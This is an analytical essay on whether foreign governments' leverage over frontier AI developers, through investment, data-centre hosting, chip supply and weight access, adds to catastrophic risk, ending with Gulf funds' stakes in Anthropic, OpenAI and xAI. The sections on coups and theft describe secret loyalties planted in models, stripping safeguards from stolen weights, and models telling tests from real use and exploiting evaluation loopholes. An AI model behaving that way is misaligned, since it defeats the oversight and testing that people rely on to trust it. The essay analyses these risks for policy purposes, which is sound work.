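# Foreign government leverage over frontier AI: whether it adds to catastrophic risk, and how to judge an investment or compute deal

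## What leverage over frontier AI is, and how a state can get it

Foreign government leverage over frontier AI is a state's ability to change what an AI developer or another government does by threatening to withdraw, seize or withhold something the other side needs. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples. Gulf state funds already hold shares in some of these companies, Gulf states provide sites for their data centres, and the United States licenses exports of the chips they use. Which governments count as foreign depends on where one is, and for most people who use frontier AI, the United States is a foreign government.

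Suppose two states deal with the same AI company. One owns 2% of it through its sovereign wealth fund and has no board seat. The other owns no shares, but a third of the company's chips are in a data centre on its territory. In a dispute, the first state can sell its shares, but the company keeps the money it raised by issuing them. The second state can cut power to the data centre or stop the company from removing the chips, and the company would lose a third of its computing capacity that day.

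Those chips matter because nearly everything a developer does runs on them. Compute usually means the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers use it for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips without the developer's help. Losing compute meant for training delays a company's next model, while losing compute meant for inference affects its customers immediately.

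The worry about foreign leverage is partly commercial and partly about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of outcomes such as mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Leverage raises that chance only when it leads to a decision that makes one of those outcomes more likely, either because someone uses it or because a developer gives way in anticipation. A government could also use its leverage over a company to insist on more safety testing.

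### Return, leverage and capability

A state that invests in AI may earn a profit, gain leverage over a developer, or become able to build and run AI itself. One deal can bring all three, but each can also come without the others.

A passive stake, meaning a minority shareholding without a board seat, a veto or access to non-public technical information, usually brings profit but little leverage. According to Roll's *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (2026), Kuwait's state fund still works mainly in this way, as an international portfolio investor. Roll examined five funds that are more active, from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. He concluded that they widen what their governments can do abroad, through holdings in fields such as arms, media and new technology and through ties with influential partners, but that for the most part they are not direct instruments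 of foreign policy. He contrasts them with Norway's fund, the largest in the world, which answers to a democratic state under close oversight, whereas the rulers of the Gulf states ultimately control theirs.

Oversight of that kind bears on whether a government would use a position for political ends, but has little bearing on the separate question of what the position would allow. Roll also concedes that the Gulf funds make decisions so opaquely that outsiders often cannot tell economic motives from political ones. This is a good reason to start from the terms of a deal. Motives may also change with a new ruler or a war, while a veto granted by contract belongs to whoever holds the shares.

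A state's own AI capability is distinct from its leverage over foreign companies. A state that buys chips and hires engineers may end up with strong models of its own but no say over any foreign company. Another may host an enormous data centre that it can switch off, but lack the people to train a model there. Woodward and Rogoyski think many states can achieve some parts of national capability, such as control over inference, deployment and data, but that nearly all are unable to train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, on the figures they use, and two countries control about 90% of the compute. A state with some capability of its own is also harder to threaten, since it can fall back on a domestic model, even a weaker one, if a supplier cuts it off.

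### What makes a threat work

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this sort of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade between the wars to gain a hold over its neighbours. Hirschman accepted that both sides gain from trade, but rejected the common view at the time that trade is politically harmless because both enter it freely and benefit. If ending the trade would hurt one side much more than the other, the side with less to lose can ask for concessions in return for continuing it. Its leverage grows with the difference between the harm to the other side and the harm to itself.

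Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, put the target's side of this as a comparison. The target gives in when complying leaves it better off than living with the threat carried out. Their version supposes that the target believes the threat. To allow for doubt, let *L* be the target's loss from a break, *C* the cost to it of doing what the state asks, and *p* the probability, as the target judges it, that the state would really go through with the break. The target then gives in when

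*C* < *p* × *L*.

The threatening state's own losses affect its leverage through *p*, because few people will believe a threat that would ruin the government that carried it out.

Anything that makes a supplier easier to replace reduces *L*, and the reduction is far from proportional to the loss of market share. Clayton and colleagues compare a state that controls 95% of some input with one that controls 85%. The first state's target has almost no other source, while the second's has a workable alternative, so the second state lacks most of the first's power even though it still dominates the market. They point to Russia, which built a domestic payment system and links to Chinese ones after 2014. The financial sanctions of 2022 then hurt it less than many had expected. They also argue that a state gains power by combining threats. A government that is a developer's investor, landlord and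 large customer can threaten to end all three relationships at once. The developer may then lose more than it would from the three losses separately, if it needs the money from one relationship to survive the end of another.

Clayton and colleagues judge that most threats are weak, because the state controls too little of the input or the target can easily find a substitute. Strong threats are hard to observe, because the state doesn't need to carry them out if the target complies, and there may be no public trace. There is no recorded case of a fund pressing an AI company. This is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it seems, but it is still some evidence, since some of the people involved would probably talk.

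### Watching through a hub and cutting others off from it

Hirschman's account deals with one state and the partner that depends on it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, examined power that comes from a position in a network. Businesses tend to route their dealings through a few central points because it is cheaper, and states with authority over those points can use them against others. Their leading example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send one another payment instructions. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

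A state can use such a hub to collect information about everyone whose traffic passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also use the hub to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Each use requires physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to that use, so a state may be capable of one and not the other. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, provided they agreed among themselves. The United States could monitor internet traffic without anyone's consent, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that another country be cut off.

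Farrell and Newman argue that newcomers to a network gain most by joining the hub that everyone already uses, so a hub's lead reinforces itself. They were answering Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had expected global networks to develop several hubs, with dependence running in both directions and inequalities fading over time. Farrell and Newman limit their claim to the short to medium term, and Russia's preparations show how a determined state can erode a chokepoint within eight years. That is a long time in frontier AI, where a lead of one or two years may count for a great deal.

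The distinction between watching and cutting off is useful for AI because different parties often hold the two powers. A company that runs a data centre is well placed to record who uses how much compute, and its home government may be able to demand those records. A government that controls the supply of chips can block their export, but it may know very little about how they are used once they are abroad. A passive investor can neither see inside the company nor shut anything down.

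### The channels

A state can acquire leverage over a frontier developer, or over another state that wants frontier AI, through at least seven channels.

- Shares and votes: an investor with enough votes, a board seat or a veto can block a decision or help to replace the managers who made it.
- Future funding: a state whose fund supplies money that a developer will soon need again can refuse to supply more.
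- Revenue from a large customer: a government that accounts for a big part of a developer's sales, directly or through companies it owns, can take its business elsewhere.
- Hosting: the host government, on whose territory a data centre stands, can withdraw permits or electricity, or resort to expropriation, which means seizing the property.
- Chip supply: a state with authority over a firm that makes chips, or the tools and materials for them, can stop deliveries.
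- Licensing: a state can refuse an export licence, its permission to send a controlled item such as an advanced chip to a named place or buyer.
- Access to weights: a state that gets hold of a model's weights can run the model on its own chips, or threaten to pass the weights on.

Unlike the other channels, access to weights mostly gives a state capability that the developer cannot take back. A developer can end a subscription or a contract, but it cannot recall a file that someone has copied. The other channels work through something the state can still give or refuse, so they last only as long as the other side needs it.

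Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index as a rough measure of how replaceable each input to chip supply is. The index squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds up the results, so a market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same concentration. United States agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Hirschman devised the index in 1945 and, as Clayton and colleagues note, meant it to measure the economic power of nations.

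| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Markets become much more concentrated closer to the physical inputs. Akimitsu adds that the danger there is losing an input altogether, since most of these inputs are such a small share of the final cost that a higher price would hardly matter. An export licence is therefore a stronger instrument here than a tariff. The figure for frontier models needs some caution because it counts usage across a dozen providers, and a buyer who needs the best model for a task has fewer than nine real alternatives.

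No state controls the whole chain. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), ASML dominates the most advanced lithography, TSMC dominates manufacturing and packaging, a few Korean and American firms dominate memory, and Nvidia dominates the chips themselves. The American designers depend on Asian factories, which depend on foreign machines. A state that restricts supply at one stage therefore risks having its own supply restricted at another, and Hirschman's comparison should count that risk as a drawback of using leverage. These links also make dependence hard to escape. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same factory.

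When a foreign company operates a data centre, two governments can have a legal claim over it. The host state has a claim because the data centre is on its territory, and the company's home state has one because international law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. The estimate is rough because it uses dollars as a proxy for computing capacity, stops in the third quarter of 2024, and includes projects worth 36% of the total whose operator the researchers could not identify. Still, it suggests that a good deal of the world's "sovereign" compute is subject to legal claims by two governments. Richardson and colleagues stress that actual control also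 depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states. In a dispute, the host can send police to the data centre, while the operator's home government can put pressure on the company's head office and, if it also licenses chips, refuse further shipments. A host that seized the machines would have useful hardware for a few years but might struggle to replace it.

### A funding round in invented numbers

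The role of alternatives is easiest to see in the case of money. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose a developer is raising $30bn at a valuation of $250bn, including the new money. A state's fund offers $5bn for 2% of the company, and many other investors have offered more in total than the company can accept. The fund then adds a condition that the company must build its next data centre in the fund's home country, at $2bn more than the site the company prefers. The company refuses, the fund withdraws, and the company sells the same shares to investors it had left out at a 2% discount, for $4.9bn. Losing the fund costs the company $100m, so even a board that was certain the fund would leave had no reason to spend an extra $2bn to keep it.

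Now suppose that investor demand has fallen. The company, again worth $250bn with the new money, needs $7bn to pay for chips it has ordered. Existing shareholders will put in $2bn, and the fund offers $5bn for 2% on the same condition as before. There are no other bidders. If the fund walks out, the company cannot pay for the chips and falls a year behind its rivals, which the board estimates would cost it $15bn. By the inequality above, the board should give in if it sees more than about a 13% chance (2 ÷ 15) that the fund would really leave.

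The fund invests the same amount for the same stake and makes the same demand in both rounds, but the loss it can threaten is 150 times larger in the second. A shareholder register wouldn't reveal this difference, because it would list a 2% stake in both cases. One more bidder would remove most of the difference. If a rival fund were ready to pay $4.5bn for the same shares, the break would cost roughly $500m, and the board could refuse the $2bn demand even if it fully believed the threat.

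The fund would also lose out by leaving, say by giving up a $1bn profit it expects on the new shares. If it already owned 10% of the company, the $15bn of damage would also cut the value of that stake by $1.5bn, and the board would have more reason to doubt the threat. A large existing stake can therefore weaken a threat to withhold new money, although it may bring votes that are worth more to the state than the threat.

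The fund's leverage also depends on when it pays. Once it has paid the full $5bn, it cannot ask for the money back, and its leverage fades until the company next needs money. If the contract instead splits the sum into five yearly payments of $1bn and lets the fund decide whether to make each one, the fund can repeat its demand every year. Less money is at stake each time, but by then the company has built its plans around the next payment.

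## The argument that such leverage leads to catastrophe, and its weak steps

A state's leverage over a frontier developer leads to catastrophe only if five things happen. The state must gain the leverage, still have it in the decisive period (the years in which AI determines who holds power over whom), and choose to use it for a harmful purpose. That use must then put the world on course for catastrophe, and everyone must fail to stop it in time.

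According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power must show that the influence exists, explain how it becomes harmful, and explain why the available means of correction would fail. Evidence that a state has a great deal of influence over AI meets only the first requirement.

### The chain as a product of probabilities

Let *g* be the probability that a deal gives the state real leverage, and *t* the probability that the leverage lasts into the decisive period. Let *u* be the probability that the state then uses it for a harmful purpose, *h* the probability that this leads to catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and *n* the probability that nobody intervenes successfully. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The risk of catastrophe by this route is *g* × *t* × *u* × *h* × *n*.

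A deal is responsible only for risk that would not have existed without it. A state that fails to get one data centre may get another, so the same calculation is needed for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the arrangement being judged. With a prime marking the counterfactual values, the added risk is

Δ = (*g* × *t* × *u* × *h* × *n*) − (*g′* × *t′* × *u′* × *h′* × *n′*).

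The result can be negative, for instance if the state would otherwise have bought the same computing capacity from a supplier that set no conditions.

Suppose a state is negotiating to host a very large data centre for a foreign developer. If the talks fail, it will probably host a smaller one for a rival developer. The two sides could also agree on a remote lock, which would let the operator disable the chips from abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes chips roughly like this, which would need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. The numbers in the table are invented.

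| Factor | Large data centre | No deal | Large data centre with remote lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*: the state gains leverage | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| *t*: it lasts into the decisive period | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *u*: the state uses it harmfully | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *h*: the use leads to catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *n*: nobody stops it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.2% | 0.075% | 0.08% |

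The deal without a lock adds 0.125 percentage points of risk, or one chance in 800. With the lock it adds 0.005 points, or one in 20,000, because the state would have had some leverage anyway. The lock is also a form of leverage, because whoever issues the permission can shut the data centre down, and the operator's home government may be able to order a shutdown.

Negotiators can change some of these factors much more easily than others. The terms of the deal largely determine *g*. The opening date, the length of the contract and the supply of replacement chips affect *t*. The amount of compute and the model weights on the site affect *h*, while locks, inspections and spare capacity elsewhere affect *n*. *u* depends mostly on who rules the state and what they want, although a deal can give them more to lose from misuse.

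The absolute numbers are unreliable. If each of five guesses is too low by a factor of two, the product is too low by a factor of 32. The steps are also linked. A government that intends to misuse leverage will bargain harder to get it, so *u* is higher among states that have leverage than among states in general. Comparisons between deals are more reliable. In the table, *t*, *u* and *h* are the same in every column, so even large errors in them would not change the ratios between the columns.

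### Amodei's ranking of actors

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked four kinds of actor by how much he fears they will use AI to seize or entrench power. He was writing about what he calls powerful AI, meaning models that outdo Nobel laureates in most fields, work unaided for days or weeks and run in millions of copies. He thinks such models could be one or two years away, but concedes that they could take considerably longer.

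He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines the second-best AI capabilities with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies that compete in AI came second. He wants them to have AI for their own defence, but worries that the tools need very few operators. A government could therefore get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own people. Non-democratic countries with large data centres came third and AI companies fourth. The companies have the models, the expertise and the users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

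Leverage over a foreign developer matters only for the third group in Amodei's ranking, countries that host data centres but depend on models that others trained. China has its own developers, so its government could do most of what Amodei fears without leverage over any American company. Amodei ranks the host countries below China and the leading democracies because they can run frontier AI at large scale but cannot advance the frontier. They could still expropriate a data centre and use the AI inside it for their own ends. In a footnote he adds that such data centres may help democracies compete with China, and that they pose little risk unless they are very large. On balance, he advises caution about putting very large ones in countries with weak institutions.

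Amodei's reason holds for today's models, because a host that seized a data centre would get at most a copy of a model that its developer would soon surpass. It is weaker for the powerful AI he is writing about, because he expects that one generation of AI may soon build the next without human help. If so, a government with such a model and a large data centre could begin to develop more advanced models itself, at least until it needed more chips.

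Seizing the building gives the host government a working model only if the weights are on site in a form it can use and the operator fails to delete or lock them first.

Amodei has a stake in the ranking. His company competes with Chinese developers and belongs to the category he placed last, which he admits is awkward. Anthropic has also sought money from Gulf investors, a choice he defended to his staff in a 2025 memo.

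### Permanent autocracy

Rulers need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, but soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes leak plans. Amodei argues that this limits how repressive autocracies can be today, and that AI would remove the limit. Autonomous drones could replace soldiers, and a model that reads every message in the country could find opponents before they organise. Once rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse, their dictatorships can no longer fall in the usual ways. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime" built on AI surveillance.

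In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out the same mechanism for seizures of power and identified three risk factors. AI systems may be loyal to a single leader, so that replacing officials and soldiers with AI removes the people who could have resisted. Someone with access to training may give a model a secret loyalty that goes undetected as the model spreads through the army and the civil service. A small group may also have exclusive access to the best models, giving it an unmatched advantage in weapons, strategy and hacking. They say heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies could all attempt such a coup.

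A foreign state could use leverage to bring about any of these conditions. It might press a developer to drop its limits on surveillance, to give the ruler a customised model, or to let the state's own engineers into the training process. Access to training would be the most dangerous of these, because a secret loyalty could affect every country that uses the model, but it would also be the hardest to obtain. A shareholder with no right to technical information cannot insert a loyalty or check that somebody else has, and a host government that controls the electricity doesn't control the training code.

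A state may not need any leverage to carry out repression at home. It could buy ordinary access to a model, or run one whose weights are public, and build a surveillance system around it. A deal therefore adds to the danger of autocracy at home only to the extent that it gives the ruler better models, more compute or fewer restrictions than other suppliers would offer.

A ruler who replaced human subordinates with AI would also have fewer people to notice if the AI stopped following orders. A coup attempted with AI could therefore end with humans, including those who planned it, losing control.

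### Military domination of other states

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), suggests that an army three years behind in AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage, though nobody knows whether AI will make either possible. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others with cyberweapons or drones while nuclear deterrence still held. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome nuclear deterrence, perhaps by using AI to find its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers, and then dictate terms to everyone.

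A lead would also have to last long enough to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if every country follows the same path. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is one year behind stays behind by a constant ratio. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio increases. For example, suppose one economy's output is 1/*y*, where *y* is the number of years left before output would become infinite, and a second economy follows the same curve one year behind. The leader produces 1.1 times as much as the follower with nine years left, twice as much with one year left, and five times as much with three months left. No real economy could follow that curve to its end, but even a few years of accelerating growth would favour whoever was ahead at the start.

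Most states that host or invest in AI are not ahead, and using their leverage would not put them ahead. They could cut power to the leading developer's chips at a critical time, slowing it down and handing the lead to another country. They could also demand military use of a model as a condition of keeping the data centre open. In both cases the outcome depends on what a larger power then does with its AI, so *h* is smaller than it would be for a state with its own frontier developers.

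Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would intervene well before anyone achieved dominance. A state that saw another approaching a strategic monopoly could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its cooling or power systems and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing that others could do this would deter each government from trying. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

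Their theory suggests a fairly low *n* for a host government that tried to dominate others with a seized data centre, because the site would be large, visible and above ground, and the state would have angered the operator's home government as well as its rivals. But the theory assumes that other governments would notice in time and be willing to attack. Amodei worries that AI surveillance and propaganda might take over a country without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate, and the same uncertainty could delay sabotage. The readiness to attack that lowers *n* could also add to the risk of war, since a missile strike on a data centre in a third country could start a conflict between the powers that had an interest in it.

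### A faster race with weaker safety work

A state can contribute to this path without leverage, threats or any wish to do harm, so *g* and *u* drop out of the chain. The developer it funds buys more compute, rivals respond, and all of them spend less time on safety than they otherwise would. The remaining questions are how much the money speeds up development and whether faster development means less care.

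The first can be roughly quantified. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in training has doubled every year for almost a decade. At that pace, a developer that gets 10% more money reaches a given level of spending about seven weeks early. If costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, the upper figure that Woodward and Rogoyski use, the gain is about four weeks. Suppose other investors would have supplied nine-tenths of the money if the state's fund had not invested. The fund then adds only 1% to the budget, and the developer gains five days at most.

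Many small contributions could still add up. Suppose state funds together supplied a fifth of the industry's money and nobody else would replace it. Assuming again that spending doubles yearly, the industry would be at most about four months further along than it would be without the funds. The gain could be smaller because money is not the only constraint. As long as a few suppliers limit the number of advanced chips, a developer spends part of any extra money outbidding others for the same chips. This changes who is ahead more than how fast the industry moves. Over several years, though, higher prices would encourage the suppliers to build more factories.

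It therefore matters which developer gets the money. If it goes to the leader, the leader's margin grows, and it could use the extra time for longer testing, though nothing obliges it to. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. He thinks democracies could use a lead of a few years over autocracies to build AI more carefully, which is one of his reasons for opposing chip sales to China. If the money goes to a company in second place, the gap narrows and both companies have more reason to hurry.

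*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises every kind of catastrophic risk from AI. It defines racing as putting the goal of being first ahead of reducing risk, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. Whether a given investment makes a company race is an empirical question. A developer short of money may cut safety research first because it brings in no revenue, and more capital would then help. The share of staff and compute a company gives to safety before and after a funding round would be useful evidence, but few outsiders can see those figures.

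Rivalry between states may put more pressure on safety than any investor does. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a more than one in ten chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind an enemy. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. A deal that brings a rival great power close to the frontier could create that sort of fear, but a minority investment by a small state doesn't.

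### Theft or loss of control of a model

A state that copies a model's weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what the copy does. Hendrycks and colleagues think one person releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards could be enough to cause a loss of control. Theft increases the number of people who could do this, and the thief is likely to know less about the model's faults than the developer does.

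Even developers struggle to find those faults. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. The report, which drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, has separate chapters on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons but none on states or companies seizing power. The fears about autocracy and military domination therefore rest more on argument than on the kind of evidence the report collects.

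A host government is well placed to steal model weights from a data centre on its territory. It can send in inspectors, recruit local staff or seize the machines. Some current chips have security features meant to protect their data from whoever operates the hardware, but few people would want to rely on these against a government with months to work on a seized machine. The most effective protection is to keep the weights of the best models off the site, though this limits the data centre to less valuable work.

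Yet a state can attempt theft without any deal. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. A capable intelligence service would try with or without a deal, so *g′* is high, and the deal adds only the difference that physical access makes. That difference could be large for a state with weak intelligence services.

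### Whether spreading power lowers the risk

Some people who fear concentrated power might welcome foreign stakes in AI. If one company or state would otherwise control the best models, several governments with some hold over them could act as a check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat exclusive access as one of the main causes of AI-enabled coups, and recommend that developers share strong capabilities with several independent parties. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer a world with several centres of power to a single state-run project that seeks a monopoly.

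How far this holds depends on the kind of catastrophe. Extra holders of powerful AI provide some protection against an actor who tries to seize power, because others of similar strength can resist. But a single actor can release an engineered pandemic. If each holder of a dangerous model independently has a 1% chance of using it to do so (again an invented number), the chance of at least one release is 1% with one holder and about 9.6% with ten. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this difference. They want rival great powers to balance one another, but they also want to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states.

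Spreading power among governments also does little for the people who live under them. Amodei considers a world of several autocratic blocs, each with powerful AI and none able to conquer the others. The people in each bloc would have no AI of their own with which to resist, so autocracy would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes more generally that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. Much depends on whether anyone can hold the decision-makers to account and contest their decisions.

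A foreign stake may not spread power in a useful way. A veto for a Gulf ruler adds a second person who can block a decision, but gives no new rights to users, courts or legislators. If the ruler and the company's managers want the same thing, the veto adds no check. A market with several developers can also become concentrated again. According to a comment recorded in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, established firms can use their control of compute and distribution to squeeze new laboratories, and antitrust authorities move slowly.

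### Whether a deal can tie a state to democracies

A government that relies on American chips and models has something to lose if it helps America's enemies. Amodei's essay of June 2026 bases a strategy on this, in which democracies form a coalition that shares chips and chip-making machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. The coalition would start with close allies and gradually admit less natural partners that were willing to meet its standards, such as rejecting AI-powered repression. On this view, refusing a deal may push the state towards China, which could be riskier than making the deal.

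As with a fund that pays in instalments, the tie lasts only while the state is still expecting chips. The developer can also come to depend on the host. If the host has a third of the developer's computing capacity, the developer may lobby its own government to overlook breaches. A commercial contract does not commit the host to Amodei's standards unless it includes them.

The fear of losing the state to China also depends on Chinese supply. It carries weight if China can offer enough chips and good enough models to replace the American ones, and much less if China needs most of its output at home. A government that wants a deal has an incentive to say it has another offer, so it is worth checking how much China could supply, and when, before assuming the state would turn to China without a deal.

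### If AI progress is slow

The argument assumes a fairly short period in which a temporary advantage can become permanent. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to catch up, governments have time to pass laws, and any advantage a state gains by misusing a data centre wears off. Amodei concedes that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically by 2030.

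Slow AI progress would most weaken the fear of military domination, which depends on a lead that others cannot close. It would weaken the fear of permanent autocracy less, because a surveillance state can tighten its hold over twenty years with models that are good but not revolutionary. Such models might still replace the ruler's informers and censors.

Very fast progress can also make a deal matter less. For example, a data centre might open in 2029 with chips that stay useful until 2034. If the decisive period comes in 2027, the building is still under construction and the host has little to threaten with. If it comes in 2045, the original chips are obsolete, and any leverage depends on what the parties have agreed since. The deal gives the host its full leverage only if the decisive period falls while those chips are in use. Uncertainty about the pace of AI is therefore a reason for a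 moderate *t*, and for shorter contracts, which leave the host with less leverage whenever the decisive period comes.

### Why "democratic" is no guarantee

Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors he worries about, and says safeguards against abuse are already eroding in some of them. In June he wrote that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He proposed that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should oversee autonomous weapons, and that the United States should ban their use at home.

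Elections and courts still make it harder for a leader to choose a harmful use, which lowers *u*, and give other people the means to stop it, which lowers *n*. But both effects depend on officials who can find out what the leader is doing and refuse to take part, and AI could take over those officials' work. An elected government that could run a surveillance system with twenty loyal staff would have lost much of what makes it safer than an autocracy. And if a democracy threatens to withdraw AI from another country, the people who would suffer cannot vote out the government that made the threat.

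Classifying a government as a democracy or a monarchy is therefore a poor substitute for asking who could block or reverse a harmful order. For a data centre, these might include a court that can halt an expropriation, a legislature that must approve it, or an operator that can shut the machines down from abroad. Any of these checks could exist in a monarchy or be missing in a democracy, though courts and legislatures that can overrule a leader in practice are much more common in democracies.

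## Gulf state funds as shareholders in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

In the Gulf monarchies, very few people could block or reverse a harmful order from the ruler, and the rulers also control the funds that invest their countries' oil wealth. Some of that wealth is now invested in American AI developers. Whether these investments give Abu Dhabi or Qatar leverage over the companies depends on what rights the shares carry and how much the companies still need from these investors.

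### The purchases

MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has invested in xAI. The table lists the purchases with a known date. The sums are what each company raised from all its investors.

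| Date | Fund | Company | Total raised and valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | MGX | OpenAI | round at a $300bn valuation |
| September 2025 | QIA | Anthropic | $13bn at $183bn |
| January 2026 | MGX | xAI | $20bn |
| February 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | $30bn at $380bn |
| March 2026 | MGX | OpenAI | $122bn |
| May 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | $65bn at $965bn |
| November 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | stock listing, $81.3bn at about $1.5tn |

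QIA confirmed its 2025 investment in Anthropic but did not disclose the amount (Maceda, *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*). The March 2026 round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). xAI has since merged with SpaceX, which listed in June, so MGX's stake in xAI is now a stake in a much larger company.

MGX has disclosed its profit on Anthropic, which allows a rough estimate of its stake. After the first day of trading on 19 November, a spokesperson put the unrealised gain at about $20bn, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17, up from a listing price of $83, valuing the company at roughly $1.76tn. If MGX had paid nothing for its shares, a $20bn gain would imply a 1.1% stake. If it had bought them all at the May valuation,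 the stake would be between 2.5% and 3%. The true stake is probably between these figures, though any shares MGX bought in the listing itself would add to it without adding much profit. For comparison, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, owns about 1% after investing more than $4.5bn, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*.

Shortly before the February round, Bloomberg's sources said MGX was considering investing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic*. To make $20bn on shares from that round alone, MGX would have had to spend more than $5bn, so it must have invested far more in 2026 than those sources expected or bought earlier at lower prices. Varghese reports that it already held a stake before February.

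### Who controls MGX

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Mubadala, one of the emirate's state funds, launched MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a full brother of its president. Roll calls him the de facto head of the country's intelligence apparatus. Tahnoon also chairs G42 and two more state funds, ADIA and ADQ. WAM, the UAE's state news agency, reported in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026) that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala and is the president's envoy to China, attended the October meeting.

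MGX is therefore not really separate from the state. The country's intelligence chief would have direct access to anything useful it learned as a shareholder.

Unlike an ordinary state fund, MGX also manages other people's money. NDTV reported that it had closed a $49bn fund with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. These investors expect a return, and MGX would find its next fund harder to raise if it sacrificed that return to Abu Dhabi's foreign policy. But investors in such funds normally leave deals and votes to the manager, so their influence is indirect. Roll also points out that Gulf governments like to present their funds as apolitical, and that subsidiaries and partnerships with private equity firms help them do so. The most telling sign of commercial motives is that MGX's board discussed selling some of its holdings at the October meeting to give its investors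 an early payout.

### How Anthropic came to take Gulf money

Anthropic first dealt with Gulf funds through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and owned about 8% of Anthropic. In March 2024, those shares were for sale. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, citing national security, according to *Anthropic is lining up a new slate of investors*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The founders had a right to challenge any buyer but did not plan to use it against other sovereign funds, including Mubadala. The shares carried no voting rights, and most went to ATIC Third International Investment, a UAE company.

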